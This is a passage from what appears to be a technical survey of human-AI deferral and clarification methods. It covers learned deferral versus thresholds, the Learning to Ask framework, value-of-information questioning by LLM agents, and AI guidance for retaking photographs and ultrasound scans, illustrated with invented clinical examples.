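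A second difficulty is that a good classifier and rejector can be hard to find, even with a good surrogate. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, studied the simplest version of the problem, in which the classifier and the rejector each divide the cases with a straight boundary. They proved that even when some such pair makes no errors, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair that does even slightly better than a coin toss, unless NP = RP. That would mean that fast randomized algorithms exist for a large family of problems widely believed to have none. For a single linear classifier, by contrast, a perfect boundary is easy to find if one exists.

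The proof uses a person who answers "no" to everything. The team then answers "yes" only where the classifier predicts "yes" and the rejector keeps the case, so its "yes" region is the overlap of two half-spaces. Any fast method for learning to defer could therefore find such an overlap from examples, a problem already known to be hard. This is compatible with consistency, which concerns where the minimum lies when the model can be anything, not how long the search takes in a restricted family.

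The result concerns the worst case, and Mozannar and colleagues offered two ways around it. The first is to write the training problem as a mixed-integer linear programme, with two yes-or-no variables for each training case, and solve it exactly, which works for datasets of moderate size. The second is to use a new surrogate that finds a perfect linear pair when one exists, provided the optimizer reaches the surrogate's minimum. In their synthetic test, all the earlier methods failed to find such a pair.

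### Adding deferral after training

Joint training is impractical for a large model that someone else has already trained. It also produces a classifier that does poorly on the cases likely to be handed over. Much recent work therefore keeps the model fixed and trains only the rejector.

In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) take an indirect route to the same rule. They imagine re-weighting the stream of cases twice, once in favour of cases that the model handles well and once in favour of cases that the expert handles well. A case that is much more prominent in the expert's version than in the model's should go to the expert. In the form closest to the theory, the weights are exp(−*s(x)*/*γ*) and exp(−*e(x)*/*γ*), where *γ* sets how strongly the re-weighting favours easy cases. Apart from a constant, their ratio is

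exp( −(*s(x)* − *e(x)*) / *γ* )

The ratio falls as the system's disadvantage grows, so a cutoff on the ratio is the same as a cutoff on *s(x)* − *e(x)*. With *γ* = 0.5 and a reading that costs 0.1, the cutoff is 0.82. The system therefore defers the rare lesions in the table at the start of this section, which have a ratio of 0.74, and keeps the blurred photographs, which have a ratio of 0.90.

This indirect method helps because nobody knows *s(x)* and *e(x)* for a single photograph, but telling two re-weighted collections apart is an ordinary yes-or-no classification task. In practice, each training case gets its weights from the model's and the specialist's observed results on it. With *γ* = 0.5 and plain error counts, a photograph that the model got wrong and the specialist got right has a weight of 0.14 in the model's collection and 1 in the specialist's. This version matches the optimal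 rule exactly only under extra conditions, including a separate choice of *γ* for the model and the expert, and the guarantee covers only one deferral penalty at a time. But an operator can change how much the system defers by moving the cutoff, without retraining.

### Experts who change and experts who need information

All of these methods assume that the person is equally reliable throughout the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) lets the expert's accuracy depend on a case's position in the sequence, *t*, so the rule compares *s(x)* with *e(x, t)*. Fatigue can lower accuracy as the sequence goes on, and practice can raise it. In one version of the system, a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one case to the next, also receives the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers.

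In the experiments, simulated experts followed accuracy curves taken from three real annotators of CIFAR-10 images. For the annotator whose accuracy fell most sharply, the system with a memory reached 93.7% accuracy, compared with 90.4% for a system that ignored time. The gains for the other two annotators were 2.2 and 0.9 points. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar gains, but there were only 200 answers per annotator, so the smallest gain could have been due to chance. Most of the benefit came from knowing how accuracy usually changes over a session. Withholding all feedback on the expert's answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points.

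Feedback matters more when the person departs from the usual pattern, but the system observes the specialist's accuracy only on the cases it defers. If it stops deferring because the specialist has had a bad hour, it can't detect that the specialist has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check. They also warn that a system that takes over when it judges a person unreliable reduces human oversight, which is dangerous if the system is the one making mistakes.

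The specialist's accuracy also depends on what information the specialist receives. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to choose both the expert and the information sent with the case. For each expert, the system finds the source with the lowest expected error plus fee, including the option of sending nothing extra, and then picks the expert with the lowest total. Suppose that the patient's history has a retrieval fee of 2 units and cuts the specialist's errors on blurred photographs from 15% to 6%. The total for deferring a blurred photograph is then 10 + 2 + 6 = 18 units, compared with 20 for the system's own answer, so it is now worth deferring these photographs with the history attached.

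Multiplying two separate losses, one for choosing the expert and one for choosing the source of advice, can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose one expert has a penalty of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and a second has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. But one natural form of the product loss scores each expert by twice the square root of the two penalties multiplied together, with lower scores being better. The first expert scores 0.60 and the second 0.40, so this method picks the second. The first expert's score is worse because it includes the high penalty with advice, even though nobody would use that option.

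Their own loss avoids this, but its measured advantage is small. In tests where all the experts were models, its average cost of errors and fees on a fact-checking task was 0.576, compared with 0.584 for a standard loss that scores every pairing of expert and source. On fraud detection, the figures were 0.253 and 0.258. These results come from development data that was also used in choosing the training settings, so they may make the method look slightly better than it is.

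### Learned deferral against thresholds

A plain threshold is good enough more often than the blurred-photograph example implies. According to Jitkrittum and colleagues, a threshold achieves the same error rate as the optimal rule at every level of deferral if ranking cases by the system's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the expert. The two orders always agree if the expert's error rate is the same on every case, which is why a specialist with a constant 2% error rate only shifted the threshold. They disagree in the table at the start of this section because the system is less accurate on the blurred photographs than on the rare lesions, but its disadvantage relative to the expert is larger on the rare lesions.

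They identify three situations in which a threshold does badly. The expert may be good at some kinds of case and poor at others. The labels may be so noisy on some cases that nobody can do better than chance, so deferring them wastes the expert's time. Or the data may have changed since training, leaving the confidence scores out of date. In all three, rejectors trained after the main model did better than a threshold. Their experts were larger neural networks, though, because the work aimed to reduce computation.

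The 2026 tests by Soen and colleagues fit this account. They paired small image classifiers with an "expert", usually a larger classifier. On clean data, a confidence threshold did about as well as their density-ratio method. The threshold did consistently worse when they corrupted the labels, made some classes rare or had the expert specialize, and it failed badly on a set of skin-lesion images with a specialist expert.

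Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, reached a conclusion that favours thresholds. They used 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, and compared two learned-deferral methods with five ways of estimating uncertainty, all using the same type of network. For the images that the system kept, they measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on eyes with glaucoma and the accuracy on eyes without it. Balanced accuracy should rise as a method defers more images, if it defers the right ones.

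Before any deferral, the seven methods had balanced accuracies between 0.67 and 0.77. Both learned methods improved at first and then got worse, one after deferring about 15% of images and the other after about 40%. One of them had learned to defer mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not it was classifying them correctly. Three uncertainty methods improved steadily, including the simplest, which measures how close the network's output is to 0.5. A fourth, Monte Carlo dropout, got worse throughout. It switches off random parts of the network and checks how much the answer varies.

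Learned deferral was also hard to control. The researchers had to train ten models for each method, one for each penalty on deferring, and small changes in the penalty caused large jumps in the share of images deferred. Thresholding sometimes produced such jumps too. The learned methods fell further behind when the researchers added noise to the images, although several uncertainty methods also did poorly. On real photographs from a different camera, no method classified well enough to make a comparison worthwhile.

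This is good evidence about two training methods on one dataset, but it hardly tests the view that the person's accuracy should decide. Neither method's training loss included any human reader's answers. Both methods learned to defer images that the model was likely to get wrong, which amounts to assuming that the reader is equally good at all of them. Under that assumption, by the condition above, the best learned rule could only equal a good threshold. The measure also ignored the deferred images, so a reader's mistakes could not have counted against either approach. Roughly 300 of the about 10,000 test images showed glaucoma, so the accuracy on glaucoma after heavy deferral may be based on a small number of eyes.

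In both theory and simulations, the case for modelling the person is therefore strongest where the person's errors vary a lot between cases and aren't correlated with the system's. Simulated experts can't show how far this is true of real specialists.

### Getting the data

Setting a threshold requires labelled cases, and learning to defer also requires data on what the person would have answered. Leitão and colleagues use the example of online fraud, where a model screens thousands of purchases a day and analysts look at perhaps 5%. The standard methods require an analyst's answer for every purchase in the training set, which is far more work than the analysts normally do.

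Mozannar and Sontag responded by training a model to predict when the person errs, using the cases with human answers, and filling in its predictions for the rest. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a simulated annotator based on real people's answers. Human answers were available for 5,000 training images and missing for 50,000. The system reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for the separately trained pair and 95.2% for the annotator alone. This is complementarity, or at least an improvement over the person. But the system classified only 52% of the images itself, compared with 79% for the separately trained pair, so the person had to label more than twice as many.

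The 5,000 images were also a random sample, and Leitão and colleagues object that real records are not random. Analysts review the purchases the model is unsure about, so their record is poor evidence of how accurate they would be on the others. A company that already uses a confidence threshold therefore lacks much of the data it would need to replace that threshold. The problem recurs at every update, because the system's deferrals determine which cases get a human answer.

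The correct answer may also be unknown. Nobody learns whether a declined purchase was fraudulent, a problem called selective labels. Skin lesions present a similar problem, because a specialist who judges a mole harmless doesn't usually send it for biopsy, and a missed melanoma may be discovered much later or never. Leitão and colleagues point to partial remedies. Fraud among approved purchases does get discovered, so an operator can take two decision-makers who decline the same share of purchases and compare how much fraud each approves. When several experts agree, their consensus can be used in place of the missing label.

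Staffing is another difficulty. A jointly trained classifier never learns the cases it would leave to analysts, so it decides them badly when the analysts are away. If one analyst is the best at every kind of case, the basic rule sends that analyst every deferred case. A new analyst has no record from which to estimate accuracy. Mou and colleagues mention work by Tailor and others (2024) that trains a system to adapt to experts who were not in its training data.

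*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, by Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), deals with several of these problems. Its method trains the classifier separately on all the cases, so the classifier can still decide when no analyst is available. A second model learns from only one analyst's answer per case and predicts how likely each analyst is to be right. An optimizer then assigns a batch of cases to minimize the expected cost of errors, within limits on each analyst's workload that a manager can change daily. With teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, the method cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods.

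That still assumes one human answer for every training case. A company whose analysts see only 5% of purchases would have to pay for more reviews, or trust the second model on kinds of purchase that no analyst has checked. The simulated analysts' mistakes depended on the details of each purchase, which is more realistic than random mistakes, but the researchers had designed those mistakes.

A clinic can find out whether this is worth doing with a fairly small test. It could ask its specialists to read a few hundred photographs with known diagnoses, chosen at random within groups such as blurred pictures and rare lesions, and including some on which the system was confident. A hundred photographs in a group would usually be enough to tell a 2% error rate from a 15% one. If the error rates are similar across the groups, a threshold adjusted for the specialist's average is probably enough. If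 they differ as much as in the table, the threshold is sending the specialist the wrong photographs.

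## The view that the system should ask for information and keep the decision

Learning to defer uses either the system's answer or the person's and discards whatever information the other had. This is wasteful when each has part of what the case requires. Pugnana and colleagues designed Learning to Ask to avoid this by having the system combine the person's input with its own data.

The argument for this view starts from an artificial task in which the right answer depends on two yes-or-no facts. In an emergency department, for example, the system might read the patient's vital signs while only the physician has heard the patient's history. Suppose the four possible combinations of these facts are equally common and each calls for a different treatment.

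| Vital signs (system) | History (physician) | Right treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Clear | A |
| Normal | Worrying | B |
| Abnormal | Clear | C |
| Abnormal | Worrying | D |

Normal vital signs let the system narrow the choice to A or B, and a clear history lets the physician narrow it to A or C. If each guesses at random between the remaining two options, each is right half the time. Deferring some patients to the physician therefore leaves overall accuracy at 50%. A model that receives both facts is right every time, because A is the only option consistent with both.

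The 50% limit depends on the random guessing. If the physician always chose A after a clear history and B after a worrying one, she would be right whenever the vital signs were normal. A rule that deferred exactly those patients would reach 75%, but a quarter of patients would still get the wrong treatment, even though the physician and the system together had all the facts needed.

### Choosing when to ask

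Learning to Ask trains three parts. One is an ordinary model, *f(x)*. Another is an enriched model, *f₂(x, h)*, which also takes the person's input *h*. The third is a rule, *r(x)*, which is 1 when the system asks and 0 when it doesn't. The input could be an opinion, a statement of how sure the person is, an extra test result or a whole medical report. With *H* for the input across all cases, the loss is

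L(*f*, *f₂*, *r*) = E[ (1 − *r(X)*) · 1{*f(X)* ≠ *Y*} + *r(X)* · 1{*f₂(X, H)* ≠ *Y*} ]

As before, *s(x)* is the system's chance of error when it answers alone. Let *a(x)* be its chance of error after asking, averaged over the answers that the person might give. The best rule is to ask when

*s(x)* − *a(x)* > *τ*

where *τ* depends on the escalation budget. If the system may ask about at most a share *β* of cases, *τ* is the smallest number, zero or above, that the improvement exceeds in no more than that share. In practice, the system ranks cases by how much an answer would help and works down the list until it reaches the budget or the answers stop helping.

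In the earlier invented example, the system made 20 errors on 100 blurred photographs and 18 on 100 photographs of rare lesions. Suppose that asking patients whether the mole has changed costs 1 unit and would cut those errors to 8 and 16. With a budget of 50%, the system should ask about all the blurred photographs and none of the rare lesions, even though the rare lesions are the cases it should defer. If the clinic allows both asking and deferring, the costs in units are as follows.

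| Photographs | Answer | Ask the patient | Defer to the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 blurred | 2,000 | 900 | 2,500 |
| 100 rare lesions | 1,800 | 1,700 | 1,300 |

Asking about the blurred photographs and deferring the rare lesions costs 2,200 units, compared with 3,300 for the best policy that only answers or defers.

Learning to defer is a special case of this method, in which the system asks for the person's verdict and repeats it, so that *f₂(x, h)* = *h*. The loss then becomes the deferral loss with no penalty for consulting the person. With enough data, asking for the verdict is at least as good as deferring, because the enriched model can always copy the verdict. It can do better if it learns to give the verdict less weight on cases that the person tends to misjudge.

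### Gains that depend on the question

In experiments by Pugnana and colleagues, asking a person for input helped a lot when the person and the system had different information, and very little when the person supplied only a verdict. In a synthetic task, a simulated expert used two features and the model used the other two. When the system asked about every case, the model with the expert's input was roughly 20% more accurate than the expert.

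Another experiment in the same paper used about 4,400 chest X-rays, each checked for four conditions by at least three physicians. The task was to say whether the patient was free of all four. When the simulated expert supplied only a final verdict, asking did no better than deferring, and both barely improved on the expert alone. When the input was the share of physicians who had reported each condition, asking was up to about 5% more accurate than deferring, with the largest gain when the system requested input on about 90% of the images. The combination did better than both the expert alone and the model alone only when the system requested input on at least 95% of the images.

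Even the 5% gain may overstate the benefit of asking a better question. The richer input pooled the opinions of several physicians, whereas the simulated verdict was a single random draw based on those opinions, so some of the gain may come from consulting more physicians.

The training method can also cancel the benefit. One version trained the enriched model first, then treated it as the expert in standard learning to defer. The enriched model was so accurate that the system relied on it heavily and never learned to do well alone. On the synthetic task, this version did worse than deferral when the system had to decide 70% or more of the cases alone. Adding a penalty of 0.2 for asking during training largely fixed the problem on the X-rays, improving accuracy by about 16% at 90% coverage. Training all three parts together avoided the problem without a penalty.

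### Asking the person to rephrase

The person's input can also be a second attempt at the original request, which requires no enriched model. Lemmer and Corso studied this arrangement in the 2023 version of their work on "deferred inference". For finding an object in a picture from a description, the procedure is:

1. The model reads the picture and the description and gives each object a probability.
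2. If the probabilities are too spread out, the system asks the person to describe the object again.
3. The model reads the picture with the new description, which gives a second set of probabilities.
4. The system multiplies the two probabilities for each object and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
5. The system checks the spread again, and either answers or makes another request, up to a fixed limit.

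The multiplication favours an object that fits both descriptions reasonably well over one that fits a single description very well. In this invented example, the person wants the middle vase.

| Vase | First description | Second description | Average | Product, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.405 | 0.15 |
| Middle | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Right | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.405 | 0.15 |

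Either description alone would lead to the wrong vase, and so would averaging them. The product picks the right one.

Multiplying the probabilities is exact only under two assumptions. If the descriptions *h*₁ and *h*₂ are independent once the picture and the intended object are fixed, Bayes' rule gives

*p*(*y* | *x*, *h*₁, *h*₂) ∝ *p*(*y* | *x*, *h*₁) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *h*₂) / *p*(*y* | *x*)

The method does not divide by *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of each object before anybody describes it. This makes no difference if all objects are equally likely beforehand. But if people usually ask for the vase in front, both sets of probabilities favour that vase, and their product counts the preference twice.

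Independence is also doubtful when one person gives both descriptions. Suppose the first description gives one vase a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and the person then repeats it. Multiplying the two descriptions' probabilities raises the first vase to 0.69, although the repetition adds no information. If the description was misleading, repeating it makes the system more confident in the wrong vase.

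### Measuring errors against requests

A method that is best with few requests may not be best with many, so a single error rate can mislead. Lemmer and Corso instead measure the error at every combination of two limits. The request rate is the average number of requests per task, from 0 to 1. The depth, *D*, is the most requests that the system may make about any one task, from 1 to 10. Their metric, the Deferred Error Volume, averages over all the combinations:

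DEV = 1/(10(*N* + 1)) · Σ error(*n*/*N*, *D*)

where *N* is the number of tasks and the sum runs over *n* from 0 to *N* and *D* from 1 to 10.

On one test set of pictures and descriptions, the error fell from 8.27% with no requests to 4.24% with an average of one request per task. Most of this drop came from simply having a second description, since keeping whichever description gave the more confident result would have cut the error to 4.55%. Across all the limits, the error averaged 5.16% for the product and 5.41% for this simpler rule.

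In a second task, a person draws a box around an object in the first frame of a video and the model follows it through the rest. One request per video reduced the error by just 1.37%. Even choosing the best available box in hindsight would have reduced it by only 16%, compared with 77% for the best description in the picture task. A likely reason is that two boxes around the same object carry almost the same information, while two descriptions can mention different features.

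The second inputs in both tests came from datasets with several annotations per object, not from a live person responding to a request. Lemmer and Corso point out that individuals have their own biases and that the quality of their answers may change as they get more requests. Annotations from different people are also probably more independent than one person's two attempts, so multiplication probably did better in these tests than it would in use. But a live person knows that the first description failed and can choose a different kind of clue.

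### Asking about part of a case

A system can also pass a small part of a decision to a person. The person's answer is final for that part, as in deferral, but the system decides the rest and produces the overall answer.

*Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* does this with two-stage classifiers. The first stage predicts simple concepts, such as the shape of a bird's bill, and the second uses them to predict the species. The system can defer each concept to a person separately. For one photograph of a sparrow partly hidden by grass, it deferred 5 of 112 concepts, including features of the bird's back and underparts that were hard to see. The person's answers corrected what would otherwise have been a wrong prediction of the species.

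Over the whole bird dataset, however, deferring concepts brought no clear benefit, because the simulated people made mistakes about the concepts too. Even correct answers may not be enough if the list of concepts leaves out something important. In a test on everyday photographs, the listed concepts could not distinguish deer from cats. Although the researchers assumed that people always got the concepts right, deferring only concepts gave 90.7% accuracy when deferral carried no penalty, compared with 91.9% for deferring only the final answer and 98.4% for allowing both. The penalty for deferring was the same for a concept as for a full classification, though the researchers expected concepts to be easier to correct. The results therefore don't show how much human effort the approach could save.

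A system that processes video can ask an expert to annotate a single frame. *Understanding Annotation Error Propagation and Learning an Adaptive Policy for Expert Intervention* (Rasanjalee, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studies software that marks abnormal tissue in endoscopy videos. An expert marks the tissue in the first frame and the software carries the outline forward to later frames, but errors build up as the camera and tissue move. A second model decides whether to request a new annotation and at which frame.

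Let *ℓ*(0) be the error over the whole video with the first annotation only, *ℓ*(0, *k*) the error after a second annotation at frame *k*, and *λ* the penalty for requesting it. The best choice is to find the frame with the lowest *ℓ*(0, *k*), and to request an annotation there if

*ℓ*(0) − *ℓ*(0, *k*) > *λ*

The rule has the same form as the deferral rule, but it also determines what the system asks about. The system has to predict these errors before the expert draws anything.

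The researchers scored the results with the Dice measure, which is 1 when the predicted region matches the true one exactly and 0 when they don't overlap. With full outlines, one request raised the score from 0.737 to 0.844 on videos of the oesophagus and from 0.547 to 0.731 on videos of the colon. Always asking at the middle frame gave scores of 0.799 and 0.682, so this fixed schedule achieved more than half the gain on both datasets. Raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.08 reduced the number of requests and lowered the oesophagus score to 0.802.

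The form of the input also mattered. Full outlines were the most accurate at first but got worse fastest, while three clicks per frame gave rougher but steadier results.

### The value of a question

An agent built on a language model can ask its user almost anything, so it has to decide what to ask as well as when. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) warns that models tend to ask generic, safe questions that yield little information unless they are rewarded for questions that reduce uncertainty. But some uncertainty has no effect on what the agent should do, and value-of-information rules, which date from 1960s decision theory, take this into account.

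Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set out such a rule for agents. Let *b* be the agent's current probabilities for what the user wants or what is true, and let *V(b)* be the expected value of the best action given those probabilities. If the user gives answer *y*, the probabilities change to *b_y*. The value of a question is

VoI = Σ *p(y)* · *V(b_y)* − *V(b)*

where the sum runs over the possible answers. The agent picks the question with the highest value after subtracting its price. If no question is worth its price, the agent acts.

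To apply this to the mole, take the earlier losses of 100 units for a missed melanoma and 20 for a needless trip to the clinic. The chance of melanoma is 10%, so the expected loss is 10 from reassuring the patient and 18 from flagging the mole. The system could ask whether the mole has changed recently. Suppose that 80% of patients with melanoma and 20% of those without it would say yes.

| Answer | With melanoma | Without | Best action | Contribution to expected cost |
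|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 8% | 18% | Flag | 0.18 × 20 = 3.6 |
| No | 2% | 72% | Reassure | 0.02 × 100 = 2.0 |

Asking reduces the expected loss from 10 to 5.6 units, so the question is worth asking if doing so adds less than 4.4 units of loss. If the chance of melanoma were 1%, a "yes" would raise it to only about 4%, and reassurance would remain the better action. The question would still reduce uncertainty on average, but it would have no value because neither answer would change the decision.

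A question's value rises in proportion to the stakes, so if every possible loss is ten times as large, each question is worth ten times as much. Dong and colleagues applied this in a version of 20 Questions where guessing an animal correctly earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease correctly earned 10. The language model estimated the probabilities and simulated the likely answers. The rule needs no confidence threshold, and it matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

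The rule did less well when the penalty for each question was higher. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, the rule scored 5.01 and the best alternative scored 3.65. At 0.10, the rule scored 1.38, compared with 2.28 for a confidence threshold. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, when asking nothing would have scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the rule should not do worse on average than never asking, so the model probably overestimated the value of its questions. Its calibration was indeed poorer for diseases than for animals. The penalty was also the same for every question, which is unrealistic if the user has already answered several, or if several agents are asking the same person.

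Sometimes an agent can learn what the user wants by acting. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares the value of asking now with the value of acting and perhaps receiving a correction afterwards. A draft that the user can easily reject may take less of their time than a question. When the researchers allowed corrections in a test with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, only their method needed fewer questions and corrections in total. This reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that deletes files, because a correction would come too late.

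In a simulated kitchen where users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, the new agent satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as the new agent. Without the examples of other users' preferences in its prompt, the new agent satisfied about 50%. A language model played the users, so the results may not hold for people who are impatient or unsure what they want.

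Both methods look only one question ahead, so they can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose an action is right only when two facts are both true, and either answer alone would leave the decision unchanged. Both methods then assign each question a value of zero, and the system asks neither.

### Objections to keeping the decision

A system that asks for information but keeps the decision can still decide wrongly. A patient may correctly report that a mole has changed, and the system may still call it harmless. A person has taken part, but no expert has reviewed the answer. Lemmer and Corso's procedure has a related weakness, because when it reaches its limit on requests, it answers no matter how uncertain it still is. A sensible design would apply the deferral rule at that point, which would restore some protection but wouldn't help when a person's reply has made the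 system confident and wrong.

A second difficulty is the lack of training data. To train an enriched model, Pugnana and colleagues need cases that include both the person's input and the correct answer, but few organisations record the input an expert would have given if asked. Requests to rephrase avoid this problem because the new input has the same form as the old one. Value-of-information agents avoid it by simulating the answers, but then they depend on how realistic the simulation is.

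Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, collect the data while the system is in use. They define the value of support as the probability that help would materially improve the agent's output. The agent asks for help when its estimate of this value exceeds a threshold, and otherwise asks with a small probability. These random requests show whether help would have mattered in cases where the agent would have acted alone, and the system uses the results to adjust its threshold. The method aims to make as few requests as possible while limiting the share of useful opportunities for help that the agent misses. In tests on diagnosis, household planning, mathematics and database queries, it asked far less often than an agent left to decide for itself, with similar or fewer missed opportunities. However, people must answer some requests even when the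 system estimates that their help is unlikely to matter.

The most serious objection is that a person may notice something nobody asked about. A dermatologist who examines the whole photograph may spot a second, more worrying lesion beside the mole. If the system asks only whether the mole's border is irregular, the dermatologist may never see the rest of it. Value-of-information rules don't account for this loss, because they include only the possibilities and answers the agent has already listed.

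Tests of asking can also exclude such discoveries by design. In *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a simulated operator holds facts that the agent needs but answers only questions about a specific object. The simulated user in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) is instructed to give only the requested detail and to refuse vague questions, such as a request for "more details". These restrictions let researchers measure how well an agent chooses its questions, but a real person might have volunteered the missing fact. A partial remedy is to show the person the whole case and leave room for a free comment alongside the question. However, the more of the case the person has to read, the less time a request saves compared with deferral.

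## Asking a person to change what the system can observe

Asking a person to change what the system can observe can take less of their attention than asking them about the case, because they don't have to judge the case themselves. For example, a patient can retake a blurred photograph of a mole without having to decide whether the mole looks dangerous.

### From active vision to requests

The idea of seeking a better view comes from robotics. In the late 1980s, researchers including Ruzena Bajcsy and John Aloimonos developed active vision, in which a machine moves its own camera to get the information it needs. A robot that can't tell whether a cup has a handle can drive round the table and look from the other side. It chooses the next viewpoint by weighing how much each move is likely to improve its answer against the effort of moving.

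A diagnostic program on a phone can't move the camera, so it has to ask, and the request may fail. Let *s* be the system's chance of error with the current view and *u* its chance of error with a good new view. Let *v* be the probability that a request produces such a view, and *c* the price of the request, where an error counts as 1. If a failed request leaves the system no worse informed than before, asking is better than answering immediately when

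*v* · (*s* − *u*) > *c*

In the running example, the system errs on 20% of blurred photographs and on 4% after a good retake, and a retake costs 0.01. Asking is therefore worthwhile if at least one request in sixteen produces a good picture. The nurse in the British melanoma trial settled about one concern for every four requests, which is well above that threshold. For the sharp photographs of rare lesions, *s* is 0.18, and another sharp photograph would leave *u* at about 0.18 too, so the request isn't worthwhile at any value of *v*.

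The system therefore has to detect that the view is insufficient, judge whether a change would help, name the right change and make good use of the new view. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, it completes all four in 66% of cases.

### Telling a photographer which way to move

*Right this way* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that read both images and text could tell a person how to change the camera's position. The intended users were people with impaired vision, who may ask a question about an object after taking a photograph that cuts off part of it. Given the photograph and the question, the model could give one of six answers: leave the camera where it is, move it left, move it right, move it up, move it down, or no movement would help.

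The test photographs came from VizWiz, a collection of pictures and questions from visually impaired people. Human annotators examined about 1,400 pictures with unanswerable questions. They agreed on a direction that might help in 291 cases, and agreed that moving the camera was unlikely to help in 230. The researchers left out the rest, well over half, mainly because the annotators disagreed. The right instruction is apparently often unclear even to people who can see the picture. Adding 300 pictures with answerable questions brought the test set to 821.

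Hardly any existing photographs have labels saying where the camera should have pointed, so the researchers made training data by cropping:

1. Start with a photograph and a question that the model answers correctly.
2. Crop the photograph so that part of the relevant object is missing, for example its left side.
3. Put the question to the model again.
4. If the answer is now wrong, label the picture "left", which would undo the crop. If the answer is still right, label it "leave it unchanged".

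For the option that no movement would help, they paired photographs with questions about unrelated objects.

Because step 3 repeats the question, the label depends on what the user wants to know. A photograph of half a jumper is enough to tell its colour, so the model learns not to request a new photograph for that question. A check for bad framing alone would still request one.

Before this training, the models rarely gave useful directions. On the 291 pictures where moving the camera might help, GPT-4o chose the right direction 19% of the time, and the largest open model, LLaVA-1.5 13B, did so 1% of the time. Training raised LLaVA's rate to between 37% and 52%, depending on how the researchers prepared the data. It also made the models less likely to tell the user to move the camera in exactly the wrong direction.

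The best trained model had an overall accuracy of 63%, compared with 60% for GPT-4o. But for 530 of the 821 pictures, the correct answer was to leave the camera alone or to give up on moving it, so a model that never told anyone to move the camera could have scored 65%. Accuracy on the other 291 pictures, where the camera should be moved, is the more useful measure.

These models are now old, and the test differed from real use. The test listed the possible movements for the model, whereas ProactiveBench, a newer benchmark, tests whether models ask for such changes at all. But each model had only one attempt, while a real user who moved the camera the wrong way could correct the mistake with the next picture. Nobody moved a camera, so the test didn't measure how often the advice would have led to a correct answer.

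### Combining camera advice with questions

*Plug-and-Play Clarifier* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines advice on aiming the camera with ordinary questions in a system for smart glasses. In the paper's example, the wearer looks at a toy and asks, "Is this a good gift?" The wearer may need to raise the camera, but no camera angle will show who the gift is for or how much the wearer can spend.

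Clarifier adds three modules to an existing model without retraining it. The text module lists the missing facts, ranks them by importance and asks about them one at a time until nothing important is missing. With this module, the small model Qwen2.5-7B correctly judged whether a request was too vague 53.0% of the time, up from 24.4%.

The vision module identifies the object that the question is about, and a detector draws a box around it. The module then applies fixed rules to the box. If the box touches the edge of the picture, part of the object is probably missing, so the module advises the wearer to move the camera in that direction. If the box is too large, it advises the wearer to step back. The module also uses two measures of sharpness to check for blur, and advises the wearer to hold still if it finds any. It repeats these checks until a picture passes.

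A third module estimates the direction of the wearer's pointing finger in three dimensions and follows that line to an object, which may make a question such as "Which one?" unnecessary.

To test the camera advice, the researchers took 500 deliberately flawed pictures with smart glasses and labelled each with the right correction. Eight models working alone gave exactly the right advice for 31.6% to 46.2% of the pictures. With the vision module, they did so for 43.6% to 64.6%. The average gain was about 16 percentage points. Only GPT-4o gained more than 20 points, from 40.6% to 61.4%, although the paper's abstract describes the gain as over 20%. The best combination, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, still gave wrong or incomplete advice for more than a third of the pictures.

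Simple geometry therefore helped even fairly strong models. But because every test picture had a flaw, the test couldn't detect needless requests, which the module's design makes likely. Its rules check whether the whole object is visible and sharp, even when the question doesn't require that, so it would ask for a better picture of the half-visible jumper. A designer could use a model trained on Liu and colleagues' cropped pictures to decide whether to ask, and the geometric rules to decide what to say.

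### Guiding an ultrasound probe

Ultrasound provides much better evidence of what happens when people try to follow such instructions. The operator must hold a probe at the right place and angle on the patient's body. *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Huh and Park, 2026) points out that if the operator misses the required view, neither an expert nor another program can recover the missing information later. Guidance software recognises the current view, shows the operator how to move the probe and, in many products, records automatically once the image is good enough. In most studies of this software, a specialist then judged the images, so the studies test the request for a better view rather than an AI system's final decision.

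The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first such product, Caption Guidance, in 2020. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used it to scan the hearts of 240 patients. Experts judged 98.8% of the scans adequate for assessing the left ventricle's size and function and any fluid around the heart.

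Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) repeated this design with different software, HeartFocus, in *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*. Eight nurses in France and the United States had half a day of training and practised on up to nine patients each. They then scanned 240 patients, and experts scanned the same patients without guidance. Five cardiologists judged all the nurses' examinations good enough for the four main assessments, without knowing who had done each scan.

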